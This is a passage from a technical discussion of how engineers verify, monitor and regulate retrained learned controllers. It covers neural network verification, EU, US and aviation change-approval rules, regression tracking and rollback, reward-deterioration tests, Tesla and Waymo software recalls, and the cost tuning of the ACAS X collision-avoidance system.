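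Some later methods don't carry over to a retrained network. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that records combinations of neuron states a verifier has shown to be impossible and skips them in later proofs. This made verification up to 1.9 times as fast. But the records are valid only for the same network, and only when the new question concerns the same or a smaller set of inputs and forbidden outputs. They can help engineers who divide a cell of one frozen controller into smaller cells, but engineers have to discard them after any retraining.

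All these methods prove facts about the network alone. A statement such as "the vehicle stays at least 10 metres from the pipe" also depends on how the vehicle moves, and every action affects what the network observes next. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes closed-loop verification as still difficult, especially when the movement follows nonlinear equations, whereas verifiers for the network alone can run on graphics processors and handle large networks.

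One way round this is to divide the proof in two, as in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024). The first part shows that the system stays safe as long as every action meets a stated condition, and the second shows that the network's actions always meet it. For a care robot that can brake at b metres per second squared, the condition might be

v²/(2b) ≤ d

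where v is its speed and d the distance to the nearest obstacle. With b = 1 and half a metre of space, the robot may drive at up to 1 metre per second, ignoring its reaction time. The first part doesn't mention the network, so after a reward change engineers need to repeat only the second. They have to redo the first as well if they fit different brakes. A robot that never moves also meets this condition, so they still have to test whether it reaches the bed in time.

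### A change with a known reach

An override that replaces the controller's output only in a defined region D gives the new controller

π′(x) = g(x) if the observation x lies in D, and π′(x) = π(x) otherwise

where π is the old policy and g the replacement. If the records of an old run contain no observation in D, the new run is the same, and its result still stands. Suppose 60 of 1,000 scenarios have such an observation. The engineers repeat those 60 and add new ones around the border of D. They have to follow each run to its end, because the robot may leave D in a different place or later than before.

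A reward change confined to the same region, D, gives no such guarantee, because the new policy may differ from the old one anywhere.

The guarantee for an override also depends on engineers leaving the network's file untouched and defining D by what the controller measures. If they define D by the robot's true position, a sensor error could trigger the override somewhere they did not test. The extra code also must not delay the controller. Van Hamersveld and colleagues say one of their main lessons was to match the rate of sensor data in flight to the rate in training, because their earlier flights had supplied data 10 to 20 times a second to a policy trained on data supplied 40 to 50 times a second.

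### Keeping the old controller

Engineers can also decide not to retrain. After their successful flights, van Hamersveld and colleagues found a bug in their training simulator. The simulator confused acceleration relative to the ground with acceleration relative to the aircraft, which made turning about twice as hard as in reality. They kept the old policy instead of training a new one in a corrected simulator, so that its results would remain comparable, and accepted that it might perform worse than a retrained one.

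The aircraft's controller had not changed, so the flight results were still valid. The simulator had changed, so van Hamersveld and colleagues ran their simulation analyses in the corrected version, with more than 62,000 episodes for the learned policy and two conventional controllers. The learned policy did best in most conditions. But it intercepted 70.2% of fast targets flying at a constant 20 metres per second, while a conventional controller that always steers straight at the target intercepted 91.8%.

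van Hamersveld and colleagues write that the correction reduced the policy's performance only slightly. Their detailed results don't establish the size of the loss, because those from the old simulator come from a harder stage of training than those from the corrected one. To measure it, they would have to run the same scenarios in both.

If the controller had been retrained, the simulations would still have needed repeating, and all 20 flight engagements would have been tests of a controller no longer in use. Keeping the old controller is therefore attractive when physical tests are expensive and the fault lies in the evaluation or training environment. In a research project, keeping results comparable is reason enough to do so. If the controller is in service, the team also has to show that it meets its acceptance criteria in the corrected simulator, because a failure there would mean it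 was approved on the basis of a faulty test.

### What regulators require after a change

For some controllers, the law also determines when a new assessment is necessary, usually after a change that may affect safety or compliance. Engineers can hardly tell whether retraining a network is such a change by reading the new reward function, so they have to do much of the testing before they know whether the law requires a new assessment.

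*Article 43* of the European Union's AI Act, which is binding, requires a new conformity assessment for a high-risk system after a "substantial modification", even if the current user simply continues to use it. A conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. Under *Recital 128*, a system counts as new if its intended purpose changes, or if a change such as a new operating system or software architecture may affect its compliance.

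If a system continues to learn in use, changes to its algorithm and performance are not substantial modifications as long as the provider determined them beforehand and the original assessment covered them. The recital describes such learning as automatic adaptation, whereas in a targeted fix engineers retrain the controller themselves and then freeze it again. The Act's general definition of a substantial modification also excludes changes foreseen in the first assessment, so a provider might be able to plan for retraining, but an unexpected failure will often need a fix that nobody planned.

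The duties for high-risk systems start later than first planned. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, they apply from 2 December 2027 to systems classified by their use and from 2 August 2028 to those in products already covered by EU safety law.

US medical regulation has a clearer route for planned retraining. A manufacturer normally needs a new submission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, unless the change is listed in a predetermined change control plan. Congress wrote such plans into law in 2022. FDA's guidance on preparing a plan is not binding, but a manufacturer must follow its plan once it has been authorised. For example, a plan could cover retraining on more data from the same kinds of patients, with fixed acceptance criteria for each group.

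In aviation, a change to a learned controller falls under the same binding rules as any other change to an approved design. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and its European counterpart, EASA, class a change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on matters such as reliability and operational characteristics. All other changes are major and go through a stricter approval procedure. Both agencies have also published guidance on machine learning, including a 2024 FAA roadmap and a 2024 EASA concept paper, but it is not binding. The FAA roadmap distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn in use. A controller that is retrained and then frozen again belongs to the first group, and each new version needs its own safety evidence.

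UN Regulation No. 156 covers software updates to road vehicles and is binding in countries that apply it. The manufacturer must have a certified process for managing updates, and must assess and record whether each update affects any function with an existing approval. If an update does, the manufacturer has to go back to the approval authority, which decides whether to extend the approval or require a new one. Certifying the process doesn't approve the behaviour of later versions, so a manufacturer that retrains a driving controller needs evidence about the new policy even if it delivers the update through a certified process.

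## Watching for regressions across versions and after release

A controller in use faces conditions that its evaluation left out. The care robot's simulator may contain only dry floors and tidy rooms, while real homes have wet floors and coats on the rug. Use also produces far more runs than testing does. If the new controller hits a door in 1 of 100,000 trips, 3,000 test trips will probably not include a collision, but a fleet of 1,000 robots each making ten trips a day will have one about every ten days. Other regressions are too small to notice in any single release, and engineers find them only by comparing many versions.

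### A record and a chart for every version

For each version, the team should store the reward terms and their weights, the training data, the random seed, the training settings, the versions of the training code and simulator, the policy file, and the result for every cell. The policy file is the hardest to replace, because training with the same seed can produce a different policy on another computer. With the file, engineers can run an old version in scenarios written years later.

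A chart for each cell shows where and when a loss began. Suppose every version of the care robot makes 1,000 test trips from each room, and the original floor is 95%.

| Success rate (%) | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Version 5 | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room | 98.4 | 98.1 | 97.5 | 96.9 | 96.2 | 95.6 |
| Charging station | 98.7 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 95.9 | 96.1 | 95.8 |

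In the living room, no release loses more than 0.7 points. If the trips are independent, the difference between two versions has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so no single step looks unusual. The loss from version 1 to version 6 is 2.8 points, more than three standard errors, and at this pace version 8 will be below the floor. At the charging station, the 2.7-point loss came in a single release, so engineers should start with whatever changed between versions 3 and 4. The floor line has to stay at 95% on every chart.

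Results from real trips can go on the same chart as a separate line. If only that line falls, the conditions of use have probably changed. If the results in the frozen scenarios fall too, the controller is more likely to be the cause.

### Tracing a loss to its cause

Suppose version 4 introduced a penalty for crossing the rug, extra kitchen examples and a lower learning rate. Engineers can retrain the controller three times, each time reverting one change and keeping the other two. If success from the charging station returns to 98.5% without the rug penalty but stays near 96% in the other two runs, the penalty is the likely cause.

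Each variant needs several training runs because results also vary with the seed. If the penalty makes no difference, all five runs without it would beat all five with it only 1 time in 252, because there are 252 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five. With three runs of each variant, the probability is 1 in 20. Even five runs can mislead, as they did in Henderson and colleagues' experiment, so engineers should confirm the result with fresh seeds.

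Retraining with other seeds may also show that the suspected change did not cause the regression. If most of those seeds reach 98.5% with all three changes in place, the released policy was an unlucky run, and the team can evaluate a policy from another seed instead.

When two changes each cause the loss independently, reverting them one at a time from version 4 won't identify either, because the remaining change still causes the loss. Engineers can find both by adding the changes to version 3 one at a time. That method fails when the loss requires two changes together, since neither does harm alone, but reverting either one from version 4 then removes the loss. It is therefore worth testing in both directions before blaming a single reward term.

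### Silent running, limited deployment and rollback

Before the new controller drives any robot, it can run silently beside the old one. It receives the same observations, and the team records its outputs, but only the old controller's actions reach the motors. This exposes crashes, slow computation and unfamiliar sensor readings, and shows how often the two controllers disagree in real homes.

When the old controller drives and the new one's outputs are only logged, the team can't see the consequences of actions the new controller would have taken. Suppose the old controller steers left around a sofa and the new one would have steered right. The log records the disagreement, but the team doesn't learn whether the way on the right was clear, and all later observations come from the left-hand route. A new controller that would shuttle back and forth between two spots might output "turn back"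 once, but the old controller drives on, so the log contains only one disagreement that looks harmless. Engineers can continue such runs in the simulator from the point of disagreement, though they then depend on the simulator again.

The next stage is therefore a limited deployment. Ten robots that each make 20 trips a day need 15 days to complete the 2,995 failure-free trips that support a claim of a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. The homes should cover every cell of the operating envelope.

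The team should set the triggers for rollback before this stage begins. Suppose it withdraws the controller after seven or more late arrivals in 100 trips from one room. This rule would trigger a rollback about 0.4% of the time if the true success rate is 98%, and about 96% of the time if the rate has dropped to 88%. A single collision with a person can be enough to justify one.

Rollback also requires a certified earlier version that is ready to install. That version passed its tests with older sensors, maps and surrounding software, so engineers have to check that it still works with the current ones. They also have to restore any override or restriction that made its known failure tolerable.

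### A test for falling rewards

Counting failures is a slow way to detect a regression if failures are rare. A reward arrives at every step, so a fall in reward could give an earlier warning. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2020; ICML 2021) presents a test for such a fall in a frozen controller whose work divides into *episodes*, such as single trips.

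The difficulty is that rewards within an episode are neither independent nor equally variable. A robot that starts far from the bed may collect low rewards for the whole trip, so 200 low rewards in a row can all have the same innocent cause. Averaging each episode into one number avoids the problem but discards information. Greenberg and Mannor instead treat the episodes as independent and measure how the rewards inside them vary together, using a *reference set* of episodes from before release. For an episode of T steps, the test calculates

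s = W₁x₁ + W₂x₂ + … + W_T·x_T, with W = 1ᵀΣ⁻¹

where xₜ is the reward at step t and 1ᵀ is a row of ones. The covariance matrix Σ contains the variance of the reward at each step and the covariance of every pair of steps. The test raises an alarm if s falls below a threshold.

For example, take an episode of two steps. The first reward has a standard deviation of 1 and the second of 2, with a correlation of 0.9 between them, so

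Σ = [1, 1.8; 1.8, 4]

and the weights are in the ratio 11 to −4. Because most of the variation is shared, subtracting part of the second reward cancels much of the noise in the first. If both rewards fall by 1, their plain sum falls by 2, or 0.68 of its standard deviation. The weighted score 11x₁ − 4x₂ falls by 7, or 1.36 of its standard deviation, so the loss stands out twice as clearly.

Greenberg and Mannor prove that if the rewards are normally distributed and the loss is equal at every step, no test with the same false-alarm rate detects more losses. If the rewards are not normally distributed, their test is still at least as sensitive as the plain average when it covers enough episodes. The test can miss losses that differ between steps. In the example, a fall in the second reward alone would raise the score. A second form of the test handles losses that affect only part of an episode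 by adding up the lowest transformed values.

A continuous monitor also has many chances to raise a false alarm. In one experiment, it tested 40 times per episode for 50 episodes, each time over two lengths of recent history, for a total of 4,000 tests. To set the threshold, a program builds thousands of artificial monitoring periods by drawing whole episodes at random from the reference set, which preserves the correlations within each episode. It runs all the tests on each period and records the most extreme result. It then chooses the threshold that only 5% of these periods would cross.

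Greenberg and Mannor tried the method on three simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, making a two-dimensional cheetah run and making a humanoid walk. They trained a controller for each, recorded between 3,000 and 10,000 reference episodes, and then changed the simulation in ways such as altering gravity, a body's mass or the cost of using the motors. False alarms stayed close to 5%. Their tests detected every increase in motor cost, usually within a few episodes. The plain average never detected it in the pendulum task, even when the cost had tripled, because the variance of some steps was up to 100,000 times that of others and the noisiest steps dominated the average.

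Greenberg and Mannor's weighted test did badly when they lengthened the pendulum, because some rewards fell while the heavily weighted ones rose slightly. Running it alongside the plain average and an older multivariate test gave reasonable results in every scenario. They report that 300 reference episodes were enough for the cheetah, which makes the method more practical for a physical robot.

These experiments all changed the environment but kept the same policy. A retrained policy may change how rewards vary within an episode, and a new reward function changes their scale, so each version needs its own reference set. Engineers can't use that set to detect a loss that was already present when they recorded it, so they still have to compare the new version with earlier ones on the frozen scenarios. With enough episodes, the test can also raise an alarm over a loss too small to matter, because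 it has no margin for small losses. Greenberg and Mannor leave adding one to future research.

A monitor that tracks only reward also misses any harm that the reward omits. If the care robot loses one point per step and nothing for knocking against furniture, a robot that starts to hit the patient's table at full speed collects the same reward as before, and no statistical test of those rewards can detect the change. But the method works on any signal that engineers can record for each episode, so they could also apply it to contact force or the distance to the nearest person.

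Controllers that continue to learn after release need a different check, because their policy can change without a new release. Biagiola and Tonella (2022), in *Testing the Plasticity of Reinforcement Learning Based Systems*, propose one that developers can run before they enable such learning. Their tool lets a trained controller continue learning in many altered environments. It produces one map of the environments the controller adapts to and another of where, among those, it loses earlier abilities. Developers can use the two maps to decide how much change in the environment they can safely leave to learning in the field.

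### Tesla's withdrawal of FSD Beta 10.3

In October 2021 Tesla withdrew a new version of its driver-assistance software within a day. Teixeira and Jin (2021), reporting for Reuters, describe two separate problems. On Saturday 23 October, before the release, chief executive Elon Musk wrote that internal testers had found a regression in some left turns at traffic lights. After the release, drivers reported collision warnings and sudden braking with no danger ahead. On Sunday Musk announced a return to version 10.2 and wrote that, internally, "it is impossible to test all hardware configs in all conditions".

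Tesla explained the false warnings in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), filed with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). It said the new software could interrupt communication between two chips when a car woke from standby. The neural networks that process video then ran irregularly and misjudged the speed of other vehicles. Tesla stopped further installations, and on affected cars it switched off the warnings and automatic braking, restored earlier software, or both. It reproduced the fault the same day and began installing a corrected version on Monday. The recall covered 11,704 cars, and Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries.

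A software error therefore caused the false braking, and nothing in Tesla's account connects it with a change of reward or training data. Musk gave no cause for the left-turn regression. A retrained network could have produced it, but that is a guess. The case is better evidence about rollback than about retraining. Tesla could act within hours because the fault appeared quickly in many cars and an earlier version was available, but its emergency measures temporarily left some drivers without automatic braking.

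### Waymo and stopped school buses

A regression at Waymo took weeks to identify. US states require drivers to wait for a school bus that has stopped with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars sometimes stopped for such a bus and then drove on too early. The cars already had a feature for moving out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users, and the new predictions sometimes caused it to classify the car as blocking the bus. The fault required both the old feature and the new prediction method, so testing the predictions alone could have missed it.

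Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September, and field monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. Engineers identified the behaviour in October while analysing a rise in such events. On 30 October Waymo decided to issue a correction outside its usual release schedule, which it installed in stages from 5 to 17 November. No cases were known before the broad deployment, possibly because a limited number of cars encounter few stopped school buses. No collisions resulted, so a monitor that counted only collisions would have missed the behaviour.

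Waymo's violations continued after the correction. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that by 1 December Waymo had received 20 citations in Austin since the start of the school year. In a letter that NHTSA published, the Austin school district counted five violations after Waymo assured it on 5 November that updates were in place, though some cars may not have had the new software yet. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* quotes an official who provided seven buses for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars and said two or three more violations followed.

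At least one later violation had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators, describes a car that stopped correctly for a bus on 12 January 2026. The car's software queried a human remote assistant about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Testing the driving software without remote assistants would not reproduce this failure.

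In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo had finished installing the correction, and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. The count alone doesn't establish that the correction failed, because only about two months passed between the broad deployment and the end of the installation, while almost a year passed between then and the inquiry. A fair comparison would use violations per encounter with a stopped school bus.

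Waymo reported when the regression appeared and which part of the software had changed, but not whether engineers retrained a network, added data or rewrote code. The case therefore shows that a change to one part of the software can cause a problem elsewhere, though the change may not have involved training. The causes of the violations after November 2025 are still under investigation.

Waymo also restricted the operating envelope after a similar problem with closed freeway lanes. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), its cars drove into freeway construction zones in Phoenix in April 2026. Waymo limited freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. On 18 May seven cars entered lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again. It began updating the software on 16 June and returning cars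 to freeways on 25 June. The recall covers software dating back to March 2022, so the problem may have been an old weakness rather than a regression.

Waymo's cars had further incidents in construction zones after the June update, and in November California barred the company from the state's freeways. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo stopped freeway service nationwide and issued another recall while still working on a remedy. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* calls the earlier recall similar, but similar incidents can have different causes. To find out whether the June update failed, engineers would have to run the November situations on the software from before and after the update.

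## Nine rounds of cost tuning in the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X

Waymo and Tesla disclosed little about what they had changed in the releases that went wrong, but the developers of ACAS X published much more. Holland and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory describe how their team revised the cost function over fifteen months, computed nine successive versions of the table and compared each with TCAS, the older rule-based system. They were preparing ACAS Xa, the variant for airliners, for a flight test in August 2013.

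### How each round worked

The cost function penalized collisions and advisories and gave a small reward for ending an alert. In each round, the team recomputed the table and simulated ACAS X and TCAS in the same encounters.

To measure safety, the team generated millions of encounters from a statistical model based on nine months of US radar data. To measure disruption and pilot acceptability, it replayed more than 100,000 recorded encounters from 21 busy areas around airports. The disruption metrics were the number of alerts and the number that required a climb or descent. The acceptability metrics included *reversals*, in which an instruction to climb changes to one to descend or vice versa, and *altitude crossings*, in which the pilot must pass through the other aircraft's altitude. The team also inspected hundreds of encounters individually and tried the logic in a flight simulator.

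ACAS X had to match or outperform TCAS on every metric. After each round, the team ranked the shortcomings, worked out which costs affected them and changed those costs. If no existing cost fitted the problem, the team could add a new one.

### Reversals and altitude crossings

Version 1 issued nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS. In one encounter, it reversed its advice ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. It also issued 54% more altitude crossings than TCAS. Many of these added to the reversals because the system first told the pilot to cross, then calculated that crossing was no longer the best option and reversed the instruction.

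The team raised the cost of a reversal and gave any further reversal in the same encounter an infinite cost. With a higher cost alone, the system could still have reversed repeatedly if the encounter kept changing. The infinite cost rules out a second reversal even if it would prevent a collision.

A count of reversals doesn't show which ones were necessary, so the team also examined many of them individually. It accepted a reversal only if the other aircraft had manoeuvred after the first alert and created a new danger. Otherwise, the system should have chosen a better first instruction.

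The team also adjusted the costs so that the system would recommend a crossing mainly when the aircraft were closing fast vertically. Version 9 issued 53% fewer crossings than TCAS. In nearly 40% of the encounters where TCAS issued a crossing, ACAS X issued no alert. Many of those aircraft were already going to pass at a safe horizontal distance.

### Fewer alerts but more climbs and descents

The first three versions issued fewer alerts than TCAS but more instructions to climb or descend. These are the most disruptive alerts because the pilot has to leave the current altitude. Comparing only the total number of alerts would have made these versions look less disruptive than TCAS.

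The team raised the general cost of an alert and added a term that grows with the difference between the aircraft's current vertical rate and the advised one. For an aircraft climbing at 500 feet per minute, an instruction to level off changes the vertical rate by 500 feet per minute, and an instruction to descend at 1,500 changes it by 2,000. If the new term is proportional to the difference, it is four times as large for the descent. Over the next six versions, milder advisories replaced many of the instructions to climb or descend.

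For example, in an encounter where one aircraft descended, another climbed, and both intended to level off 500 feet apart, TCAS told the pilot to descend through the other aircraft's altitude, then to climb, then to level off. ACAS X alerted slightly later and told the pilot only to level off, which the pilot was about to do anyway.

A higher alert cost can also increase collision risk, as in the simplified alert example. Holland and colleagues report that all nine versions were substantially safer than TCAS, but they give exact figures only for the last. So readers can't tell whether the new alert costs made the system less safe than it was in earlier versions.

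### The results for version 9

The paper's summary table and the text of its results section disagree on several figures.

| Metric | Change from TCAS, summary table | Change from TCAS, results text |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of a near mid-air collision | −59% | −59% |
| All alerts | −59% | −50% |
| Disruptive alerts | −28% | −28% |
| All alerts when aircraft level off 1,000 feet apart | −71% | −55% |
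| Disruptive alerts in the same situation | −55% | −76% |
| Reversals | −65% | −68% |
| Altitude crossings | −53% | −53% |
| Strengthened alerts | +6% | +6% |

The risk ratio was 3.60% with TCAS and 1.48% with ACAS X. Near collisions caused by the system fell by half. For near collisions the system failed to prevent, the paper gives a TCAS figure of 1.90% and an improvement of 66%, which are inconsistent. A figure of 1.98% would match both the improvement and the total, so 1.90% is probably a misprint.

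None of these discrepancies changes which system did better, but they would matter to a team using version 9 as the baseline for version 10. If version 10 had 53% fewer alerts than TCAS, it would be an improvement on one of the version 9 figures and a regression on the other.

Holland and colleagues also reported alerts by location, which is similar to reporting them by cell. The reduction in alerts ranged from 43% around Saint Louis to 67% around Portland, and from 25% to 82% across classes of airspace. They didn't give a similar breakdown for collision risk.

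### The increase in strengthened alerts

A strengthened alert tells the pilot to climb or descend faster than first instructed, for example at 2,500 feet per minute instead of 1,500. Version 9 of ACAS X issued 6% more of these alerts than TCAS, so it did not meet the rule that it perform at least as well as TCAS on every metric.

Holland and colleagues explain that ACAS X starts with the mildest advisory expected to be safe and strengthens it if the aircraft keep getting closer. TCAS often starts with a climb or descent and weakens it later. In the recorded encounters, TCAS weakened such an alert to a level-off more than 9,200 times, while ACAS X did so 14 times. The increase in strengthened alerts is therefore plausibly a side effect of making first alerts less disruptive, and the team reported it. But the paper mentions no margin for strengthened alerts that the team had set beforehand.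 A stricter process would have required either another round of tuning or a revised criterion for the next version.

The importance of the 6% increase depends on how the team counted. Suppose TCAS issues 100 alerts and strengthens 10, and ACAS X issues 41 in the same encounters. If the number of strengthened alerts rose by 6%, ACAS X strengthens 10.6 of its 41, or 26%, so each alert is more than twice as likely to be strengthened. If the share of alerts that are strengthened rose by 6%, ACAS X strengthens only about four, fewer than half as many as TCAS. Holland and colleagues don't specify which they mean.

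### Automated tuning for parallel runways

Changing one cost at a time would show more directly what each change does. Smith (2013) did this in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization for Closely Spaced Parallel Operations through Surrogate Modeling* for ACAS Xo, a variant for special procedures such as simultaneous approaches to parallel runways. TCAS alerts so often during these approaches that pilots sometimes switch off its manoeuvre instructions.

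ACAS X had 46 design parameters, and Smith notes that the effect of changing them by hand can be hard to predict. He selected five for automated tuning, including the alert cost. A program tested 40 combinations on 100,000 simulated approaches, fitted a statistical model to the results and used it to choose 80 more combinations. It looked for the lowest value of

0.95 · (risk ratio) + 0.05 · (nuisance alert rate)

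where the nuisance alert rate is the share of harmless encounters in which the system alerts. The best combination had a nuisance alert rate of 12.9%, compared with 35.8% for TCAS. It left two near collisions out of the 1,429 that occurred without any system, while TCAS left or caused seven. Smith reports that the tuned system also outperformed TCAS on other sets of encounters that he had not used for tuning.

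In a weighted score, a gain on one metric can offset a loss on another. One rejected combination left only one near collision but had a nuisance alert rate of 15.3%. It scored 0.0083, compared with 0.0078 for the winner, which had one more near collision but a nuisance alert rate 2.4 points lower. A difference of one near collision could easily be due to chance, but the score would rank the two combinations the same way if the difference were real.

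Smith then reset the five tuned parameters to their ACAS Xa values one at a time, keeping the other four as tuned. Raising the alert cost 50% above its ACAS Xa value cut the nuisance alert rate from 20.5% to 12.9% and left the number of near collisions unchanged, but it increased the number of encounters with a strengthened alert from 279 to 596. This is probably because a later first alert leaves less time, so the aircraft has to climb or descend faster. The search's score didn't include strengthened alerts, so it didn't penalize this increase. ACAS Xo still strengthened alerts in far fewer encounters than TCAS, which did so in 1,562.

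Holland and colleagues' team also raised the alert cost, so later alerts may have contributed to its 6% increase as well.

### Limits of the comparison with TCAS

The developers of ACAS X chose the costs, ran the tests and wrote the paper. It charts alert numbers for all nine versions, but gives only the first and last results for reversals and crossings. It therefore shows that the team corrected the worst faults of version 1, but not how many regressions occurred in between.

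Using TCAS as the baseline could also have hidden regressions between versions. If one version had 60% fewer reversals than TCAS and the next had only 20% fewer, both would pass.

The team used the same recorded encounters to find faults and to report the final results. Holland and colleagues do not mention a held-out set of encounters, so part of the improvement may be specific to these recordings.

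The recordings may also favour ACAS X because they come from a programme that monitors TCAS manoeuvre instructions, and probably consist mainly of encounters in which TCAS alerted. ACAS X can get credit for not alerting in these encounters, but the set contains few encounters that could show it alerting where TCAS did not. The millions of modelled encounters don't have this limitation, but the team used them mainly to measure safety.

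The overall figures also depend on the mix of traffic. About half of the recorded TCAS alerts in the United States occurred when aircraft passed 500 feet apart under a procedure that is rare in other countries. ACAS X issued 67% fewer alerts in these encounters, so its overall advantage could differ elsewhere. Estimates of its safety vary too. Lee and colleagues reported only a 17% reduction in near collisions in random simulations of an ACAS X prototype.

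### Independent tests at NLR

Sybert Stroeve of the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) later tested published versions of ACAS Xa. In *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, he argues that tuning and evaluation are closely connected because designers adjust the costs until the simulations give good results. The table can then come to depend on simplifications in those simulations, so he wants certification authorities to use sufficiently independent tests.

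One such simplification was to simulate each encounter without errors in measured altitude, then add a random error to the final vertical distance. Testers of ACAS Xa did this, but it ignores the fact that altitude errors can change the system's advice. In one of Stroeve's encounters, two aircraft are descending and only one pilot follows instructions. Without sensor errors, ACAS Xa first tells this pilot to keep descending, then reverses to a climb, and the aircraft pass 1,376 feet apart. With some errors, it tells the pilot to descend faster, which leads to a near collision.

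Stroeve used four sets of 50,000 encounters to compare the usual method with simulations that included altitude errors from the start. The usual method underestimated the probability of a near collision in three of the four sets.

| Encounters | Increase for TCAS | Increase for ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Straight paths | 0% | 0% |
| Horizontal turns | 5.6% | 63% |
| Changes in vertical rate | 8.0% | 20% |
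| Both | 5.8% | 10% |

Stroeve suggests that excessive fine-tuning may explain the larger increases for ACAS Xa. He didn't test this by tuning the costs again with the errors included. The 63% also exaggerates the practical difference, because ACAS Xa had a much lower risk than TCAS in encounters with turns, so a small absolute increase is a large percentage. Still, the result shows that a table tuned in one simulation can look safer there than in a more realistic one.

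Pilot behaviour usually had a larger effect than the sensors or the choice between TCAS and ACAS Xa. Holland and colleagues applied the same standard model of pilot response to both systems in their safety tests. This makes the comparison fair, but the result may not hold for pilots who respond late or not at all.

Independent testers can run the finished system, but they can't easily trace a fault to a particular cost. Stroeve notes that the published standard contains hundreds of pages of algorithms but not the reward function, and that the tables come as separate files.

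He also tested ACAS Xu, the variant for large drones, which advises a remote pilot how to stay well clear of other aircraft. In one simulation, two drones at the same speed converged at an angle of 45 degrees. The equipped drone turned away as advised, turned back towards its course as soon as the advice allowed, then had to turn away again, and never got past the other drone. Computer scientists call this a *livelock*, in which processes keep reacting to each other without finishing their tasks. The drones stayed at least 1.4 kilometres apart, so the simulation would have passed a test that counted only near collisions.

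The livelock arose partly because the simulated pilot always turned back at the first opportunity. ACAS Xu also derives this advice from its cost tables through a further approximation, so the costs themselves may not be at fault. A progress metric, like Waymo's criterion for improper stops, would detect the problem whatever its cause.

### Tuning a neural network instead of a table

ACAS Xu uses separate tables for horizontal and vertical manoeuvres because a combined table would take up terabytes of memory. A neural network could handle both together, but an earlier one performed worse than the tables, partly because nobody had properly tuned its reward. In *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System*, Cone, Owen and colleagues (2022) tried to close this gap by tuning the reward automatically.

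They fixed the penalty for a near collision and varied the penalties for alerting, reversing and ending an alert. Without a penalty for ending an alert, the network could avoid the reversal penalty by ending a climb alert and starting a descent alert a moment later. The table that Holland and colleagues tuned had a small reward for ending an alert, which could have encouraged this. But it produced 98% fewer complex alert sequences than TCAS, so this probably didn't happen often.

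For each metric M, such as the share of encounters with an alert, Cone and colleagues calculated

S = ½ · (M/M_target)² − ½

where M_target is the result of the ACAS Xu tables. A rate twice the target adds 1.5 to the score, while a rate half the target subtracts only 0.375, so a large gain on one metric can't easily make up for a large loss on another. The weights were 0.05 for near collisions, 0.80 for alerts and 0.15 for reversals. They gave alerts so much weight because many of the networks avoided collisions by alerting in almost every encounter.

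The same reward could produce very different controllers. The team trained three networks on each set of penalties, and the three trained on one set alerted in 19%, 92% and 32% of encounters. Such variation caused the optimisation program to keep returning to the same region of penalty values as if it were worth exploring, so the team chose some of the penalties by hand. Exactly computed tables avoid this problem because the same costs always give the same table.

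After 147 rounds, the team selected a set of penalties whose three networks behaved fairly similarly, and tested the best of them.

| Controller | Near collisions | Alerts | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network before tuning | 0.62% | 16.0% | 1.87% |
| Network after tuning | 0.24% | 21.6% | 0.47% |
| ACAS Xu tables | 0.10% | 19.5% | 0.29% |

Tuning reduced near collisions by 61% and reversals by 75%, but it increased alerts by 35%. The tuned network was still worse than the tables on all three metrics, so it would fail a rule that required equal or better performance. It may perform worse in practice than it did in the final test, which used the same encounters as the tuning.

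### ACAS X in 2025 and 2026

Regulators have accepted ACAS Xa, but installation has been slow. The US standard for the equipment took effect in February 2020, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped accepting new TCAS applications in March 2022. According to undated FAA slides, the agency had not yet granted any certifications under the new standard. European rules accepting ACAS Xa took effect in March 2025 and cover aircraft that may carry more than 19 passengers (FlightGlobal, *European legislation clears aircraft to fly with ACAS Xa collision-avoidance systems*).

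Interest in ACAS X grew after an airliner and an army helicopter collided over the Potomac River in January 2025, killing 67 people. Different alert costs in ACAS Xa would not have prevented this collision, because both TCAS and ACAS Xa suppress manoeuvre instructions at low altitude. Either system would have given only a traffic alert, according to the FAA's TCAS programme manager, quoted by FlightGlobal. In a simulation of the accident, a prototype of the helicopter variant, ACAS Xr, warned the helicopter's crew 73 seconds before the collision.

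AIN (2026) reports that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) wants ACAS X on aircraft that must now carry TCAS, either as a retrofit or in newly built aircraft. The ALERT Act, a House bill, would set up a committee to develop recommendations on such a requirement. According to a House Armed Services Committee summary, the new committee would consider expected changes to the ACAS Xa performance standard, among other matters. NTSB staff analyzing the proposals warned that overly detailed provisions could harm the introduction of ACAS Xa.

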